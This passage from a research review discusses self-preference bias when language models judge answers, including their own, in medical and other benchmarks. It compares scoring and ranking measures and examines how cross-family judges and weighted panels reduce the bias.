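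If judges did not favour their relative's answers at all, including those rankings would roughly halve the effect, to about 0.6 positions. If 1.27 is a simple average, the two results together imply that judges favoured their own answers by about 1.4 positions and their relative's by about 1.2, compared with answers from other families. Shared preferences within a family are a simpler explanation than self-recognition, which could explain this only if the judges often mistook a relative's answer for their own.

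The judges might also have favoured answers that happened to fit the five criteria. To test this, the researchers removed the criteria for 100 questions and asked the judges to rank the answers only by overall quality. The average bias was 1.26 positions, about the same as before, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers.

For another 200 questions, the researchers showed the judges which model had written each answer. The judges' self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding the names had not reduced it.

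This differs from the effect of the labels on story selections. One possible reason is that a judge can recognize its own selection from a label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" only if it can identify itself as that model, whereas "your own selection" identifies it directly. The judges also saw eight names at once, and the other models' reputations may have influenced the ranking.

### Simulated consultations

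The researchers repeated the main test with 200 role-play cases for medical teaching from the MedSP1000 collection. Each of the eight models played the doctor, and Mistral Small 3.1 always played the patient. The judges then ranked the doctors after two, four, six and eight turns.

Self-preference in the conversations was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, about half as strong as for the written answers, and did not clearly change with conversation length. Qwen3.5-122B's conversations ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight, but Qwen3.5-122B ranked them higher than the other judges did at every length.

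Longer answers generally did better. Among the written answers, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 positions. But length does not consistently explain self-preference, because judges showed less of it for their longer written answers and more for their longer conversations.

### Style, task or measure

The bias appeared when the models' writing was present and disappeared when it was not. But the studies also measured different things, so this difference does not establish that writing style causes self-preference.

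The medical judges had to rank eight answers without ties, so a tiny difference in quality could move an answer by a whole position. The same judges also gave scores, which allow a closer comparison with the story experiment. Averaged over the eight medical judges, an answer's own author scored it only 0.17 points higher than the others did, on a scale of 0 to 5. In the story experiment, the difference averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges, on a scale of 1 to 7. Both differences are about 3% of the range, while the ranking difference of 1.22 positions is 17% of the seven positions that an answer can move.

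Scores and ranks can even disagree about whether a single judge favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing answers. This can happen when a judge is strict, because it gives every answer a low score.

The measure does not explain the whole difference. The 0.18 points in the story experiment vanished when the researchers removed two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. All eight judges showed the medical bias. In the consultations, it remained at 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations when the researchers put each judge's scores on a common scale.

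Writing style could account for the rest, but so could medical content. Suppose one model follows a newer guideline that the others don't. It will recommend the newer treatment and rank its own answer highly, and Answer Rank Bias will count this as self-preference even if the model is right. Physicians had not finished checking the answers, so Ansari and colleagues could not separate harmful cases of self-preference from legitimate ones.

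Judges don't always favour their own answers when the writing style is left intact, which also suggests that style is an incomplete explanation. Yang and colleagues kept the original wording of everyday answers and compared only those of nearly equal quality. Of their 20 judges, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of others. On their scale, where 0 means no bias, the results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average of about +0.02.

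Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges supported related models more when two answers were similar in style. Similarity, measured by comparing embeddings of the texts, did not predict support (p = 0.91). But this measure would miss habits such as using lists or hedging claims.

A more direct test would be to restyle the medical answers with an outside model and have the same judges rank them again. Answer Rank Bias suits this test better than the DBG score because all judges rank the same version of an answer. If the rewriter made an answer worse, the model that originally wrote it and the other judges would all see the worse version. A clear drop in the bias would then suggest that wording contributed to it, although judges would still have little room to differ on very good or very bad answers.

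### Judges from other families

A developer can also avoid self-preference by using a judge that wrote neither answer. The answers then don't need rewriting, so there is no risk of losing details. But the medical results suggest that the judge should also come from a different model family than either author.

When many models compete, no single judge is unrelated to all of them. A panel can solve this by ignoring the votes of judges related to either of the two models being compared. In the medical study, for example, judges from Google and Qwen could decide between an answer by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Claude Sonnet 5.

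Counting models' votes for themselves can affect a leaderboard. With all eight judges voting, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's votes for itself, their average ranks are about 4.7 and 4.5, so the order reverses. This calculation still includes GPT-5.6 Terra's votes on Sol's answers, and removing them would probably worsen Sol's average rank further.

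Awuni and colleagues found a similar sensitivity among older open models. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that gave all four model families equal weight. The equal-weight panel matched the experts in only 57.1% of cases, judged against verdicts on which two human experts agreed. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched in 42.1%.

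If no outside judge is accurate enough, a developer can still change how the judge decides. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The baseline judges scored answers one at a time, so some of the improvement may come from comparing the answers directly.

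### What a panel adds

A panel helps most when its judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide how two short texts relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first. For each item, 100 people had already given an answer, and the majority answer counted as correct.

Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

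effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the first collection of items, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, any number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

| Collection | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
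|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three collections, but identifying that judge required human answers. Agreement among judges was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

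A panel of ten open models did somewhat better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where it was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Using different model families did not remove the shared errors. The researchers also drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one group of answers. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when every vote was treated as independent, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

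These limits apply to mistakes that judges share, such as favouring long answers. But a panel can dilute self-preference, because each judge favours a different model. In an eight-judge panel, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 positions moves its average rank by only about 0.37 positions.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge each other's answers and turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The rating a model gave itself ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating the others gave it. The researchers then trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the panel's average, which narrowed the range to between 15% below and 4% above.

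On 100 new prompts with human ratings, the adjustment raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of all ten judges' ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89. This does not contradict Kohli's results, because Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.65 is for a typical judge, not the best one, and they rated whole models instead of single items. The correlations are also based on only ten models.

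Making judges agree more can even make their judgements match people's less closely. The network normally uses the similarity between each answer and the judge's own. When Zhang and colleagues removed this information, the judges agreed with each other slightly more, but their average correlation with people fell to 0.51. The researchers also warn that a panel's average will reinforce any bias that most of its members share.

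Another option is to weight judges by their agreement with people. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses the weights that best matched human ratings, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the vote, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5%. The panel agreed with parents' ratings at a kappa of 0.55, about the same as the 0.52 between two parents.

With these weights, the panel relies almost entirely on a single judge. All three judges were also among the seven models the benchmark evaluated, so Claude Opus 4.6's scores had most of the weight in grading its own answers. A developer who wants to keep such weights could set a judge's weight to zero whenever that judge or a model from its family wrote the answer.
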